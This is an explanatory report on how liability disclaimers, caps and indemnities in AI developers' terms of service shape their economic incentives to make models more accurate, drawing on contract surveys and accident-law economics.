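# How liability disclaimers and indemnities affect AI developers' incentives to make models reliable

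## How a contract decides who pays when a model is wrong

Companies that build AI models mostly sell access to them under contracts, which usually make the customer bear the loss when a model gives a false answer. A company that does not pay for its errors may have less reason to prevent them. Economists have debated this effect for ordinary products since the 1970s, and generative AI has revived the debate.

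In this report, reliability means how often a model's outputs are correct in actual use. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. The developer is the company that builds a model and sets the contract under which others use it, and a deployer is a business that uses the model in its own work or product.

### Following one false answer

Suppose a software firm, the deployer, builds a supplier-checking tool on a developer's model, and a furniture maker subscribes. When an employee of the furniture maker asks about a timber yard, the tool wrongly reports that the yard is under investigation for fraud. The furniture maker drops the yard and pays $10,000 more for the same wood elsewhere. The employee also repeats the claim to two other firms, which cancel their orders with the yard, and the yard sues for defamation.

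The furniture maker wants its $10,000 back, so it starts with its contract with the deployer. It needs a warranty, a contractual promise about quality that gives the customer a claim if the promise is broken. If the deployer had promised that its supplier reports were accurate, the furniture maker could sue on that promise. More likely, the contract contains a disclaimer, a clause by which the seller refuses warranties or responsibility for outputs, such as "we do not warrant that reports are accurate". An on-screen warning tells the user during use that outputs may be wrong, and it need not be a contract term. According to *Generative AI Disclaimers*, a guide by the law firm FBT Gibbons, businesses are finding that they need AI-specific disclaimers for their own products to limit liability.

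Suppose the deployer pays anyway, perhaps to keep the account, and then tries to recover the money from the developer. In the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement for businesses, OpenAI's only warranty about how the product performs is that the services will match their documentation "in all material respects". A false sentence about a timber yard would almost certainly not breach that warranty, though a feature that stopped working as documented could. OpenAI does not promise that content will be accurate, and the customer is "solely responsible" for evaluating whether outputs are accurate and suitable. Other providers use similar terms. Vorys, a US law firm, describes contracts in which the provider warns of hallucinations, declines to warrant accuracy and has the customer agree to check outputs before relying on them.

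Two other terms limit any claim that survives. A liability cap sets the most a developer will pay. OpenAI's cap for businesses is the amount the customer paid in the previous twelve months, so a deployer that spent $30,000 in that time could recover at most $30,000, however many of its own subscribers it had to compensate. An exclusion of consequential damages bars claims for losses that result from a failure, as distinct from the value of the failed service itself. If subscribers leave the deployer after hearing the timber story, the deployer cannot recover the lost profit. Neither limit applies to gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

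People who use ChatGPT directly contract with its developer, with no deployer in between. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), they use outputs at their "sole risk", and OpenAI's liability is capped at the greater of twelve months' payments or $100. A subscriber at $20 a month could recover at most $240, and someone on a free account could recover at most $100.

The timber yard signed nothing, so no disclaimer or cap binds it, and it can try suing anyone in the chain. The contracts settle who reimburses whom afterwards through an indemnity, a promise to pay another party's losses from specified claims, usually claims by outsiders. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) gives the example of a bookshop that might sell an infringing novel. The shop has the publisher promise to cover any claim, and the publisher gets the same promise from the author, the only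 person in the chain able to prevent the problem.

AI contracts often include the reverse promise, a user indemnity, in which the user pays the developer's losses from claims linked to that user. Most of the 86 products that Newman and Sawicki surveyed have one. Under OpenAI's business agreement, the deployer covers third-party claims related to its own applications, so if the timber yard sues OpenAI over the tool's answer, OpenAI can require the deployer to pay. The agreement caps what OpenAI could owe the deployer for the false answer, but the cap does not apply to indemnities, so there is no limit on what the deployer could owe OpenAI for the same answer.

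OpenAI changes some of these terms for US government buyers. Their version of the agreement, approved in April 2026, does not require the customer to indemnify OpenAI, and it lifts the liability cap for death or personal injury caused by OpenAI's negligence. Federal agencies generally may not sign open-ended indemnities, so the first change probably reflects the law more than the buyer's bargaining power. The accuracy disclaimer and the twelve-month cap remain.

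*Artificial Intelligence as a Litigation Multiplier*, a note by the law firm Baker Donelson, reports that familiar contract principles resolve most AI disputes. The provisions it lists as shaping outcomes include accuracy disclaimers, liability limits and "flow-down" terms, which one firm in the supply chain passes on to the next.

### First-party losses and third-party claims

The furniture maker's $10,000 is a first-party loss, meaning harm to the customer who signed the contract. In this case, the customer made a bad decision based on a false answer. The timber yard's lawsuit is a third-party claim, meaning one brought by someone outside the contract. The label depends on the contract. The furniture maker signed with the deployer, not the developer, so if it sues the developer directly, its claim is a third-party claim under the developer's contract, and the deployer's indemnity may well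 cover it.

Indemnities mostly deal with third-party claims. Developers advertise the copyright indemnity, a promise to defend a customer whom a copyright owner sues over outputs and to pay the resulting costs. OpenAI's *Service terms*, as updated in November 2026, make such a promise to API customers (those who build on its models) and enterprise customers. It covers claims that outputs infringe a third party's intellectual property, with a list of exclusions. If the supplier report had reproduced a photographer's picture of the yard, the indemnity might have covered the photographer's claim. It does not cover the $10,000 or the defamation suit, which is not an intellectual property claim.

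Losses from hallucinations, by contrast, are often first-party, because the person who reads the false answer is usually the one who acts on it. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) reported that ChatGPT would still draft a contract on request after OpenAI had reworded its policy on legal advice. Someone who signs a defective draft loses their own money, and no outsider sues. OpenAI's terms for its financial products likewise leave customers responsible for the decisions they make using those products. Its terms for agents, which act on a user's behalf, make the user responsible for the agent's transactions, so a mistaken purchase is also a first-party loss, even though it happens before anyone has read the agent's output.

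### The basic model of care

How much should any of this matter to the developer? The standard way to think about it comes from the economics of accidents. Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, sets out the model in its simplest form, for injurers and victims who have no contract with each other. Adapted to a developer whose contract may shed part of the loss, it has the developer choose a level of care x (more testing, better training data, a slower release) to minimise

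c(x) + s·p(x)·H

where c(x) is the cost of that care, p(x) the chance of an error, which falls as care rises, H the harm an error causes, and s the share of the harm that the developer bears. Society as a whole bears the cost of care plus all of the expected harm, so the developer's sum matches society's only when s = 1. In that case the developer keeps spending until the last dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. At s = 0.01 it stops much sooner, when the last dollar still prevents $100 of harm.

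The socially optimal number of errors is above zero. In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, Shavell (2002) works through an accident that causes harm of 100. The last three columns below apply the formula to his figures for an injurer who bears all, half or none of the harm.

| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Injurer's total, s = 1 | Injurer's total, s = 0.5 | Injurer's total, s = 0 |
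|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 | 8 | 3 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 | 10 | 6 |

An injurer with full liability takes moderate care, which is also best for society because high care would prevent more accidents but cost more than it saved. An injurer with no liability takes no care, and neither does one who bears half the harm, because moderate care costs 3 and saves that injurer only 2.5. An injurer's share of the harm has to exceed 60 percent before moderate care saves them more than it costs.

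Shavell describes the judgment-proof problem, in which an injurer too poor to pay for the whole harm takes too little care. A liability cap lets a rich company get into a similar position by contract, because the company doesn't have to pay for harm above the cap.

Suppose a developer could fix a known fault for $1 million, preventing 1,000 errors that would each cost a customer $10,000. The fix would save customers $10 million and leave society $9 million better off. But if the contract caps liability at $100 per error, the fix would save the developer at most $100,000 in liability, at least $900,000 less than it costs. For the fix to break even on liability alone, the developer would have to bear $1,000 of each $10,000 loss.

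The $100,000 figure is a high estimate. It assumes that the disclaimer fails every time, that the errors affect 1,000 different customers, and that every one of them makes a claim, though few people sue for $100. The customers must be different because OpenAI's cap applies to each customer's claims in total, so once one error has used up the limit, further errors affecting that customer add nothing. The cap also means that the developer pays the same for a $10,000 mistake as for a $1 million one. This is arguably the worse distortion, because severe errors are the ones most worth preventing.

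### What else could pay for the fix

Avoiding liability is only one way a developer can earn back the cost of a fix. Customers might pay more for a model that makes fewer errors, more of them might sign up, or a reputation for accuracy might bring them back. Geistfeld (1997), in *Products Liability*, adds that a large enough group of well-informed shoppers can push sellers to make products safer for everyone, including buyers who never looked into safety.

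When buyers know the risks and bargaining takes little time or money, shifting liability between buyer and seller changes the price but not how much care the seller takes. This result is called the Coasean benchmark, after the economist Ronald Coase. Geistfeld derives it from what he calls the "full price", which is the purchase price plus the loss the buyer expects to bear.

Suppose the developer in the example has 100,000 customers and other costs of $200 a year for each. Without the fix, 1,500 customers a year lose $10,000 each, an expected loss of $150 per customer. The fix costs $10 per customer and prevents 1,000 of those errors, which cuts the expected loss to $50. If the developer sells at cost and disclaims all liability, an informed customer adds her expected loss to the price, so she compares $350 without the fix ($200 plus $150) with $260 with it ($210 plus $50). If the developer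 is fully liable, it must include the payouts in its price, so the price itself is $350 or $260. In both cases the customer prefers the version with the fix, and the contract determines only whether she pays $210 and bears the remaining risk or pays $260 and the developer bears it.

Disclaimers even have an advantage in the benchmark case. *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* describes an idealised model from Daughety and Reinganum (2010) in which society does better with no liability at all, because firms take the right amount of care anyway and lawsuits cost money. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. If each payout in the example took a lawsuit, the $260 contract would cost about $310.

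Much depends on the assumptions, though. Daughety and Reinganum explicitly assume that customers can observe the firm's care before they buy, which is hard to believe of a model's accuracy. They also assume that the firm knows no more than its customers about the chance and size of harm, and that it learns nothing in private between the sale and the accident. Finally, they assume that the cost of care rises in proportion to output. This fits AI poorly, because a fix to a model costs about the same whether a thousand people use it or a hundred million. With 1,000 customers and the same error rate, the $1 million fix would prevent ten errors and would not be worth making under any contract.

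Outsiders such as the timber yard buy nothing from the developer, so they cannot pay extra for accuracy or take their business elsewhere, and the developer's prices don't reflect their losses. A user indemnity partly fixes this by making the deployer pay the yard's claim. The deployer is a customer, so it can demand a better model or a lower price. This works only if the deployer foresaw the risk and has the money to pay.

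In *Restraining ChatGPT* (December 2023), Sarel asked, before choosing a liability rule for chatbots, whether there was a market failure to correct, since the models might become accurate enough without legal pressure. People who have since looked at developers' contracts hold three views. The first is that disclaimers weaken the incentive to reduce errors, because developers bear almost none of the resulting losses and prices do not make up the difference. The second is that disclaimers leave the incentive intact, because a customer who cannot sue can still pay less or leave. The third is that copyright indemnities strengthen incentives, because a developer that pays for infringing outputs has a reason to prevent them.

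The disagreement is about three factual questions. Do customers pay more for reliable models, or choose developers for their reliability? Are disclaimers legally enforceable, or do developers bear more of the harm than their contracts state? Do firms that bear liability change their products, or do they only raise prices and buy insurance?

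## What terms of service disclaim and what copyright indemnities cover

The clauses that left the furniture maker without its $10,000 appear in the public terms of nearly every generative AI product. Newman and Sawicki, law professors at the University of Memphis and the University of Miami, published the first large survey of those terms in August 2026. They combined the venture capital firm a16z's list of the 50 generative AI websites with the most monthly visits with a list of the products that clients of Jayaram Law, a technology law firm, most wanted to follow. The lists named 101 products, and the survey kept 86 of them. Research assistants downloaded each product's terms, and any policies those terms incorporated, between January and May 2025. At least two assistants then coded each set by hand, and Newman and Sawicki resolved the differences.

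| What the terms do | Products (of 86) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude or limit warranties | 84 | 97.7% |
| Exclude whole categories of damages | 83 | 96.5% |
| Allow changes without the other party's consent | 83 | 96.5% |
| Require a user indemnity | 75 | 87.2% |
| Purport to void negligence claims | 73 | 84.9% |
| Cap damages | 72 | 83.7% |
| Void earlier promises | 58 | 67.4% |
| Send disputes to arbitration | 47 | 54.7% |
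| Bar class actions | 44 | 51.2% |
| Indemnify the user over outputs | 2 | 2.3% |

The sample mixes developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic with companies that sell photo editors, video tools and writing aids, some of which probably run on another company's model. Newman and Sawicki call them all "providers".

Most of the warranty exclusions follow a formula from US commercial law. They offer the product "as is" and exclude by name the warranty of "merchantability", a promise that goods are fit for ordinary use, which the law otherwise adds to a sale. They usually disclaim "representations" too, to try to block tort claims over misleading statements as well as claims for breach of contract. Newman and Sawicki counted warranty exclusions of any kind, so the 97.7 percent figure does not measure how many providers specifically mention false answers. This makes little difference to a customer,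 because an "as is" clause covers everything, including accuracy.

A merger clause makes the written contract replace anything the seller said beforehand. Suppose the deployer's salesperson had told the furniture maker that the supplier tool was right 99 times in 100. Without a merger clause, the furniture maker could try to sue over that statement, but with one, a US court would probably reject the claim.

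The negligence clause is the most closely related to care, since a negligence claim depends on whether the provider took reasonable precautions. Some providers require users to accept the risk. Under Anthropic's consumer terms for its model Claude, use of the service is "solely at your own risk". Others go further and disclaim all liability for anything that results from using the product, as Adobe does for its image generator, Firefly. Newman and Sawicki write that these blanket disclaimers appear to be broader than any found in earlier surveys of online terms, and that nobody yet knows whether courts will enforce them.

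Of the 72 caps, 24 equal whatever the user has paid, 7 are a fixed sum, and 41 combine the two, typically by taking the greater. Providers that offer free products may combine them because a free user has paid nothing, and a court might refuse to enforce a cap of $0. The fixed sums range from $50 at the video tool InVideo to $500 at the photo editor Luminar AI. In the earlier example, the developer had to owe $1,000 per error, twice the highest of these sums, for the $1 million fix to pay for itself on liability alone.

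Newman and Sawicki describe a hypothetical user whose contract contains only the kinds of clause found in more than half of the products' terms. That user loses access to the courts, gives up claims for negligence and claims based on earlier promises, and would probably recover no more than $100 after winning in arbitration. This slightly overstates the user's difficulty, because the terms of 31 products with arbitration clauses still allow suits in small-claims court. But small-claims court is suited to individual losses. When an error costs thousands of people $100 each, a class action is usually the only practical way to make the provider pay, and the terms of 44 products bar class actions.

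The generative AI terms restricted how users could pursue disputes less often than terms in other industries did. Newman and Sawicki found that 55 percent required arbitration and 51 percent barred class actions. They compare these figures with an earlier survey of online terms in other industries by the legal scholar Andrea Boyack, in which the shares were 66 and 65 percent. The AI terms were also fairly neutral on who pays the costs of a dispute, and only one set expressly required the user to pay them.

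Newman and Sawicki included only products whose public terms are the main contract with the customer, so they excluded four enterprise products, including IBM Watson, whose buyers typically sign private documents as well. They also excluded the cloud infrastructure services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, on the grounds that these raise different copyright questions. The figures therefore describe the terms that people and small firms accept by clicking, and are of little use for judging what a bank negotiates. This large gap matters most for the bottom row of the table, because the large developers put their copyright indemnities in their business terms. Each product also counts once, so ChatGPT has the same weight as a niche photo editor.

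### Who pays for an infringing output under public terms

Of the 75 products whose terms require users to indemnify the provider, 64 apply the indemnity when the user breaches the terms, and 60 apply it when a claim arises from use of the service generally. Only ten name AI outputs as a trigger, but the wording about general use is broad enough to cover outputs, since the service is meant to produce them.

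The terms of thirty-six products also require users to promise that their use will not infringe anyone's copyright or other intellectual property. A user who breaks this promise breaches the terms, which in most cases triggers the indemnity. Newman and Sawicki object that no user can honestly make the promise. The model's output is partly random, the user usually cannot tell whether it resembles a protected work, and copyright law imposes liability even on people who infringe by accident.

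Copyright damages can be large because US law lets a court award them per work without proof of loss. These statutory damages can reach $30,000 a work for innocent infringement and $150,000 for wilful infringement. In Newman and Sawicki's example, a jury orders a provider to pay $300,000 for ten infringing outputs, and the provider passes the full cost to the user who wrote the prompts.

Newman and Sawicki accept that most providers have a commercial reason not to pursue their own customers, but they give two reasons to worry. The US recording industry sued individuals for sharing files in the 2000s, and one of them faced a $1.92 million verdict over 24 songs. And if copyright suits bankrupted an AI company, the trustee winding it up would have to raise money for its creditors and might be obliged to pursue former users. The bankruptcy argument is stronger because a trustee has no future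 sales to protect. The record companies are a weaker comparison because they were suing people who copied music instead of buying it, so they had fewer sales to lose than a provider would if it sued its subscribers.

Only Adobe Firefly and SummarizeBot promise in their public terms to indemnify users over outputs, and only in certain circumstances. Newman and Sawicki argue that publicity has given ordinary users the opposite impression. OpenAI's Copyright Shield, a promise to pay its customers' copyright costs, won favourable headlines in November 2023 but never covered most ChatGPT users.

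### Terms for coding assistants

Coding assistants are a useful test of these terms because their errors can end up in products that other people rely on. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) examined 14 documents governing nine coding tools, including GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Replit and the assistants of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It used the versions online on 12 February 2026. Two researchers independently coded the clauses on ownership, liability, data and delegated use, then discussed the ambiguous ones until they agreed.

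The terms of service reviewed all give users whatever rights the provider has in the generated code and make users responsible for whether the code is correct and lawful. GitHub's terms, for example, require users to ensure that Copilot's suggestions break no law and infringe nobody's rights. Replit warns that generated code "may be erroneous or incomplete" and accepts no liability for its accuracy.

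The tools' terms differ more on lawsuits by outsiders. Replit requires users to cover any loss it suffers from their use. Cursor requires users to indemnify it for unauthorised use, legal violations and content they submit. JetBrains, which makes programming software, expressly includes claims relating to the user's outputs in its indemnity. If a customer shipped faulty generated code and someone sued JetBrains over the damage, the customer could have to pay, even though JetBrains supplied the code.

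Treude also raises a problem with how the terms treat agents, which is that whatever an agent does counts as the user's own use of the service, however many steps the agent took unsupervised. This makes sense when a programmer reads each suggestion before accepting it, but less so when an agent edits dozens of files on its own, because the contract still assigns responsibility to a person who may not have reviewed the changes. The terms also place duties on users that the products rarely display. A programmer may see the clause about checking outputs once, in a long legal text, when opening an account.

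The study is small, and Treude presents the findings as preliminary. Several of the documents, including Anthropic's, are consumer terms, so the comparison leaves out some protections that business customers get. The study still shows that Newman and Sawicki's main result appears outside early 2025 and beyond the chatbots and image tools that dominate popularity rankings.

### How copyright indemnities spread

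Business customers, meanwhile, were getting more protection from copyright claims. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, already offered some, but only for its coding tool. On 7 September 2023, Microsoft extended protection to its other Copilot services, telling paying customers that they could use the outputs "without worrying about copyright claims", according to the law firm Proskauer. IBM made a similar promise for its watsonx platform on 28 September, and Google followed in October.

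Synthedia's *Google Adds Broad Generative AI Indemnity* quotes two Google Cloud executives as saying that Google's indemnity for training data was "actually not a new protection", because the company's standard intellectual property indemnity already covered its AI services. The October announcement added cover for what the models generate.

OpenAI announced Copyright Shield in early November and updated its business terms on 14 November, according to the archived copy of its *Business terms* (2023). On 19 December, Anthropic announced that its new commercial terms, effective 1 January 2024, would indemnify business customers, according to a post on the legal blog network LexBlog. By then, five large companies had made or widened such promises in less than four months. Proskauer's *Anthropic Joins the Party Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* also lists Adobe and Shutterstock,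 and notes that the protection generally excludes free versions.

The public terms did not change to match. When Newman and Sawicki's assistants collected them more than a year later, the terms for 75 products still required users to indemnify the provider, and the terms for two required the provider to indemnify users.

### What the large developers cover

The main promises now look like this.

| Developer | Customers with cover | What the indemnity covers | Main conditions |
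|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | API customers; ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare | The service and its outputs | Safety features left on; no infringement the customer should have foreseen; no altered outputs; no beta services |
| Anthropic | Paying business customers | Training data and outputs | No use the customer should know infringes; no claim arising from the customer's own changes or inputs |
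| Google | Google Cloud customers | Training data and outputs | Responsible AI practices; listed services only |
| Microsoft | Paying Copilot customers | The service and its outputs | Content filters left on; no attempt to infringe |
| Adobe | Firefly users | Outputs | Certain circumstances only |

Indemnity coverage depends on the customer's plan as much as on the company. OpenAI's business agreement applies to ChatGPT Business, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. But the output indemnity in OpenAI's service terms of November 2026 lists only the Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare versions of ChatGPT. The general indemnity in the May 2025 version of the business agreement excludes claims arising from customer content, which includes outputs. A design studio on ChatGPT Business that published an infringing image would therefore apparently not be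 covered. It might also owe OpenAI money, because the same agreement makes customers pay for third-party claims related to their content.

Google's cover depends on the product and the model. Google Cloud says its public terms automatically give customers both of its indemnities, one for training data and one for outputs. Its April 2026 list of qualifying services includes the Gemini, Imagen and Veo models, but only in "generally available" versions, so models in preview have no cover on that platform (Google Cloud, 2026). OpenAI also excludes its beta services and a feature that creates synthetic voices from text. A business that uses the newest models early therefore often does so at its own risk.

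Google Cloud also hosts models from other companies. An earlier version of its terms, reproduced in *Googleの利用規約(AI/MLサービス)*, excluded claims arising from those models and from customers' own models. Two deployers using the same cloud could therefore have different protection if they picked different models.

All the developers' indemnities depend on how the customer behaves. OpenAI does not pay if the customer disabled, ignored or failed to use its citation, filtering or safety features. Microsoft requires customers to use content filters and not to try to generate infringing outputs, according to an unsigned comparison of vendor contracts on stateofai.pages.dev. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* have no separate condition about filters, but they exclude claims to the extent that they arise from the customer's breach of the agreement. Both OpenAI and Anthropic refuse cover where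 the customer should have known about the infringement. Someone who asks for a picture of a famous cartoon character and prints it on T-shirts would probably not be covered.

Small differences in wording can decide a claim. OpenAI's output indemnity does not apply where the customer modified the output or combined it with another company's products. Read literally, this exclusion would remove cover from a studio that cropped an infringing photograph in other software, even though the crop had nothing to do with the infringement. Anthropic's indemnity excludes claims only "to the extent" that they arise from the modification, so the same studio would have a much better argument.

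Both indemnities are narrower than the phrase "intellectual property" suggests. Neither company covers trademark claims over outputs used in trade, so the customer bears the risk if a generated logo resembles a competitor's. Anthropic's first version, in 2024, listed patents, trade secrets, trademarks and copyright. The current version covers any intellectual property right but excludes the practice of a patented invention that appears in an output. After these exclusions, the coverage is mostly for copyright.

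The indemnities also cover only what the customer owes to someone else. If a court found that an image in a deployer's advertising campaign infringed a photographer's copyright, the developer might pay the photographer, but the deployer would still have to pay to withdraw and replace the campaign. The developer runs the defence, and under Anthropic's terms the customer can reject a settlement only if it requires an admission of wrongdoing or liability, or imposes a continuing obligation.

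The indemnity also does not automatically pass down the supply chain. OpenAI's agreement gives no rights to third parties, so if a photographer sued the furniture maker over a picture in a supplier report, the furniture maker could not claim indemnity from OpenAI. It would need an indemnity from the deployer, which deployers do not always give. IPsoft, a business software vendor, excludes claims over infringing outputs from its indemnity. The comparison on stateofai.pages.dev reports that Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, offered no broad indemnity for outputs as of 2025.

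### What the same contracts promise about accuracy

OpenAI and Anthropic treat false outputs very differently from infringing ones. The table compares a business customer's position in each case, based on OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, OpenAI's current service terms, and Anthropic's commercial terms.

| | An outsider's copyright claim over an output | The customer's own loss from a false output |
|---|---|---|
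| OpenAI's promise | Defends the customer and pays the damages | No promise that content will be accurate |
| OpenAI's cap | None | Twelve months' payments |
| Fixing the problem | Must obtain the rights, change the service or end the contract with a refund | No promise to correct defects |
| Anthropic's promise | Defends the customer and pays the judgment | Disclaims that outputs are accurate, complete or error-free |
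| Anthropic's cap | None | Twelve months' fees |

Suppose a deployer spent $30,000 with OpenAI over the past year. If its tool reproduces ten photographs and a court awards the photographer $30,000 for each, OpenAI pays the full $300,000, provided the deployer has met the indemnity's conditions. If the tool instead issues false reports and the deployer pays its subscribers $300,000 in compensation, the deployer could recover at most $30,000 from OpenAI, and probably nothing.

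The copyright indemnity is valuable because it has no cap. Adobe's general liability limit for Firefly is the greater of $100 and three months' payments, and an indemnity capped at that amount would be almost worthless against statutory damages. OpenAI has also agreed not to materially reduce its output indemnity without the customer's written consent, whereas in most of the public terms that Newman and Sawicki read, the provider can change any term it likes.

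OpenAI has a duty to fix an infringing service but no similar duty to fix errors. If it reasonably believes that a service is likely to face an infringement claim, it must buy the necessary rights or alter the service, and it can end the contract only if neither is commercially practicable. For errors, the customer has only OpenAI's warranty about documentation. Anthropic does not offer that warranty, and its warranties cover only its authority to sign the contract and its compliance with its own corporate rules.

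OpenAI's cap has an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, so the company could in principle owe more than the cap if it knowingly ignored a dangerous fault. Anthropic's terms exempt only indemnities from its cap, although the cap applies only as far as the law permits.

However, Anthropic asks less of its customers than OpenAI does when outsiders sue. Customers must indemnify Anthropic for claims related to their inputs or to use that breaks its rules. These categories don't include a false answer produced by ordinary, permitted use. If the timber yard sued Anthropic for defamation over such an answer, Anthropic would probably have to pay its own costs, whereas OpenAI could pass its costs to the deployer in the same situation. Neither company promises to protect the deployer if the yard sues the deployer directly.

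Anthropic requires customers that deploy its models to warn their own users not to rely on factual statements in outputs without checking them independently, because the statements may be false, incomplete, misleading or out of date. If the furniture maker saw such a warning on screen, the deployer's contract with the developer may have required it.

OpenAI's terms on errors have become less favourable to customers since 2023. Under the earlier *Business terms*, customers indemnified the company for claims related to their inputs. The current agreement, which took effect on 31 May 2025 according to the OpenAI community forum post *New OpenAI Services Agreement*, extends this indemnity to "Customer Content", meaning inputs and outputs. It also adds a disclaimer of OpenAI's liability for any customer content. The earlier terms already required customers to cover claims related to their own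 applications, so the change matters most to businesses that use ChatGPT directly.

The older terms also expressly covered claims over the data used to train OpenAI's models, while the 2025 agreement refers only to claims that the services infringe. This may make no practical difference, since the models are part of the services, but customers can no longer point to explicit wording about training data. The January 2026 agreement keeps an intellectual property indemnity, the twelve-month cap and the exclusion of consequential damages, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, which last captured it in October 2026.

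### Whether any standard terms cover false outputs

No indemnity in OpenAI's or Anthropic's standard terms pays for a customer's loss from a false output. The generative AI indemnities that Google, Microsoft and Adobe offer cover intellectual property claims. Of 86 products, Newman and Sawicki found two whose terms do not exclude warranties. Omitting that exclusion leaves the customer with, at most, whatever warranties the law implies, and is not itself a promise of accuracy.

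Even for high-stakes work, where buyers have the most to lose, standard terms can leave the risk of errors with the customer. Under the terms for OpenAI's healthcare version of ChatGPT, customers must verify the information every time and must not base decisions about a patient primarily or solely on the output. The terms also prohibit using the product to analyse medical images, and state that OpenAI's services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. A hospital on these terms gets an uncapped indemnity if an output infringes a copyright, but it has to negotiate separately if it wants OpenAI to share the cost of a wrong answer.

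## The view that disclaimers weaken the incentive to reduce errors

Critics of liability disclaimers think developers have too little reason to prevent errors they will never pay for. *Fixing the Galactic Disclaimer Problem in AI Warranties*, a November 2024 post from Stanford Law School, makes this argument bluntly. It says that AI contracts rarely contain meaningful warranties, predicts that developers will not add them "out of their own free will", and calls for mandatory warranties of accuracy, reliability, safety and five other qualities.

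That argument is incomplete, because in the Coasean benchmark prices give the developer a reason to fix faults however the contract assigns liability. Critics therefore have to explain why prices would not have this effect for AI. Economists have worked out several possible reasons, mostly for ordinary products.

### When customers cannot see how accurate a model is

Daughety and Reinganum point out that if neither customers nor a court can observe how much care a developer takes, no enforceable contract can make the price or the damages depend on that care. De Chiara, Manna and Singh analyse this problem mathematically for AI in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (2026).

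They consider an expert, such as a doctor, architect or lawyer, who uses AI to choose between a safe option and a risky one. Take a lawyer deciding whether to settle a client's case or go to trial. Settling earns the lawyer nothing extra and harms nobody. A trial earns the lawyer V. But with probability q the case is weak, and then a trial costs the client H and does the lawyer's reputation damage worth d. Events run in this order:

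1. The developer starts from a baseline accuracy that everyone knows, spends money in private to raise it, and sets a price.
2. The lawyer sees the price but not the spending, guesses the accuracy, and decides whether to buy.
3. The AI recommends settling or going to trial.
4. The lawyer can pay k to check the recommendation, which catches a hallucination with probability m.
5. The lawyer settles or goes to trial, and someone pays for any harm.

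Accuracy here means the chance that a recommendation rests on sound information. A recommendation that does not is a hallucination, which is right by luck half the time. An AI with an accuracy of 0.5 therefore gives the right recommendation 75 percent of the time. In the 2025 version of the paper, De Chiara and colleagues give examples of errors a check might catch, such as invented court cases or a diagnosis that does not fit the symptoms.

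Suppose first that the lawyer has to compensate the client, and a disclaimer stops the lawyer from recovering anything from the developer. The lawyer then bears all the consequences, so the lawyer checks exactly when a check is worth its cost to everyone involved. But the developer invests nothing in accuracy. If the lawyer expected high accuracy and paid for it, the developer could save money by delivering only the baseline and still collect the high price. The lawyer foresees this and pays only for the baseline. Charging more would not prove that the AI is better, because a high price generally signals quality only when a better product costs more to make per unit.

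Now suppose that the developer has to compensate the client whenever the lawyer follows a wrong recommendation. A hallucination harms the client only if the case is weak, which has probability q, and the AI happens to recommend a trial, which has probability one half. Each unit of extra accuracy therefore saves the developer qH/2 in expected compensation. If the lawyer checks, the saving is smaller, because the lawyer catches a share m of the hallucinations before they do any harm. The developer keeps investing until the marginal cost of accuracy, c′(Δ), equals the saving:

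c′(Δ) = qH/2 if the lawyer does not check

c′(Δ) = (1 − m)qH/2 if the lawyer checks

Here Δ is the gain in accuracy over the baseline. Suppose q = 0.4, H = $100,000, m = 0.5 and the baseline is 0.5, and that a trial earns the lawyer $40,000 and a check costs $1,000. Suppose also that a gain of Δ costs the developer $50,000 × Δ², a function invented for easy arithmetic and not taken from the paper. The marginal cost is then $100,000 × Δ, which equals the $20,000 saving without checking at Δ = 0.2 and the $10,000 saving with checking at Δ = 0.1.

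| Who compensates the client | Does the lawyer check? | Accuracy | Developer's spending | Chance of harm to the client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | Yes | 0.5 | $0 | 5% |
| Developer; lawyer has $150,000 of reputation at stake | Yes | 0.6 | $500 | 4% |
| Developer; lawyer has $20,000 of reputation at stake | No | 0.7 | $2,000 | 6% |

The most accurate AI in the table also does the most harm. A lawyer who can pass the loss to the developer, and has little reputation at stake, follows every recommendation to go to trial, so nobody catches the remaining hallucinations. This is moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else bears the loss. A disclaimer removes the user's moral hazard but creates it for the developer, who then has less reason to reduce errors.

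Even so, developer liability produces a larger net gain in this example because the lawyer takes more of the strong cases to trial. For the lawyer with $20,000 at stake, the average case produces a net gain of $13,600 when the developer is liable and $10,450 when the lawyer is. These totals include the lawyer's earnings, the client's losses, the damage to reputation, and the cost of checking and improving the AI.

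The lawyer in the middle row checks only because the potential damage to their reputation is so large. A check is worth paying for only if a bad result would change the lawyer's decision. When the developer pays for the client's loss, a lawyer who discovers a hallucination can still earn $40,000 by going to trial, with a 40 percent risk of damage to their reputation. Settling is better for the lawyer only if that damage would exceed $100,000 (V/q, or $40,000/0.4). The check must also cost little enough to be justified by the errors it catches.

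De Chiara and colleagues find that the better choice between expert liability and developer liability can change as AI improves. When the AI's baseline accuracy is very low, the expert ignores it under either rule. At middling accuracy, checking the AI's output can prevent a lot of harm, so leaving the loss with the expert may be best even though the developer then invests nothing. As baseline accuracy rises, checking prevents fewer errors, and eventually it is not worthwhile under either rule. Developer liability is then clearly better, because only that rule gives the developer a reason to improve the AI further. It becomes the better rule somewhat before that point, at a baseline of about 0.65 in their numerical example. A disclaimer that made sense for an early chatbot may therefore be harder to justify for later ones.

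In their analysis, developer liability is always better for low-risk tasks, where the expert would take the risky option even without AI. Under either liability rule, the expert acts on a favourable recommendation without checking it, so shifting the loss to the developer does not remove any useful checks.

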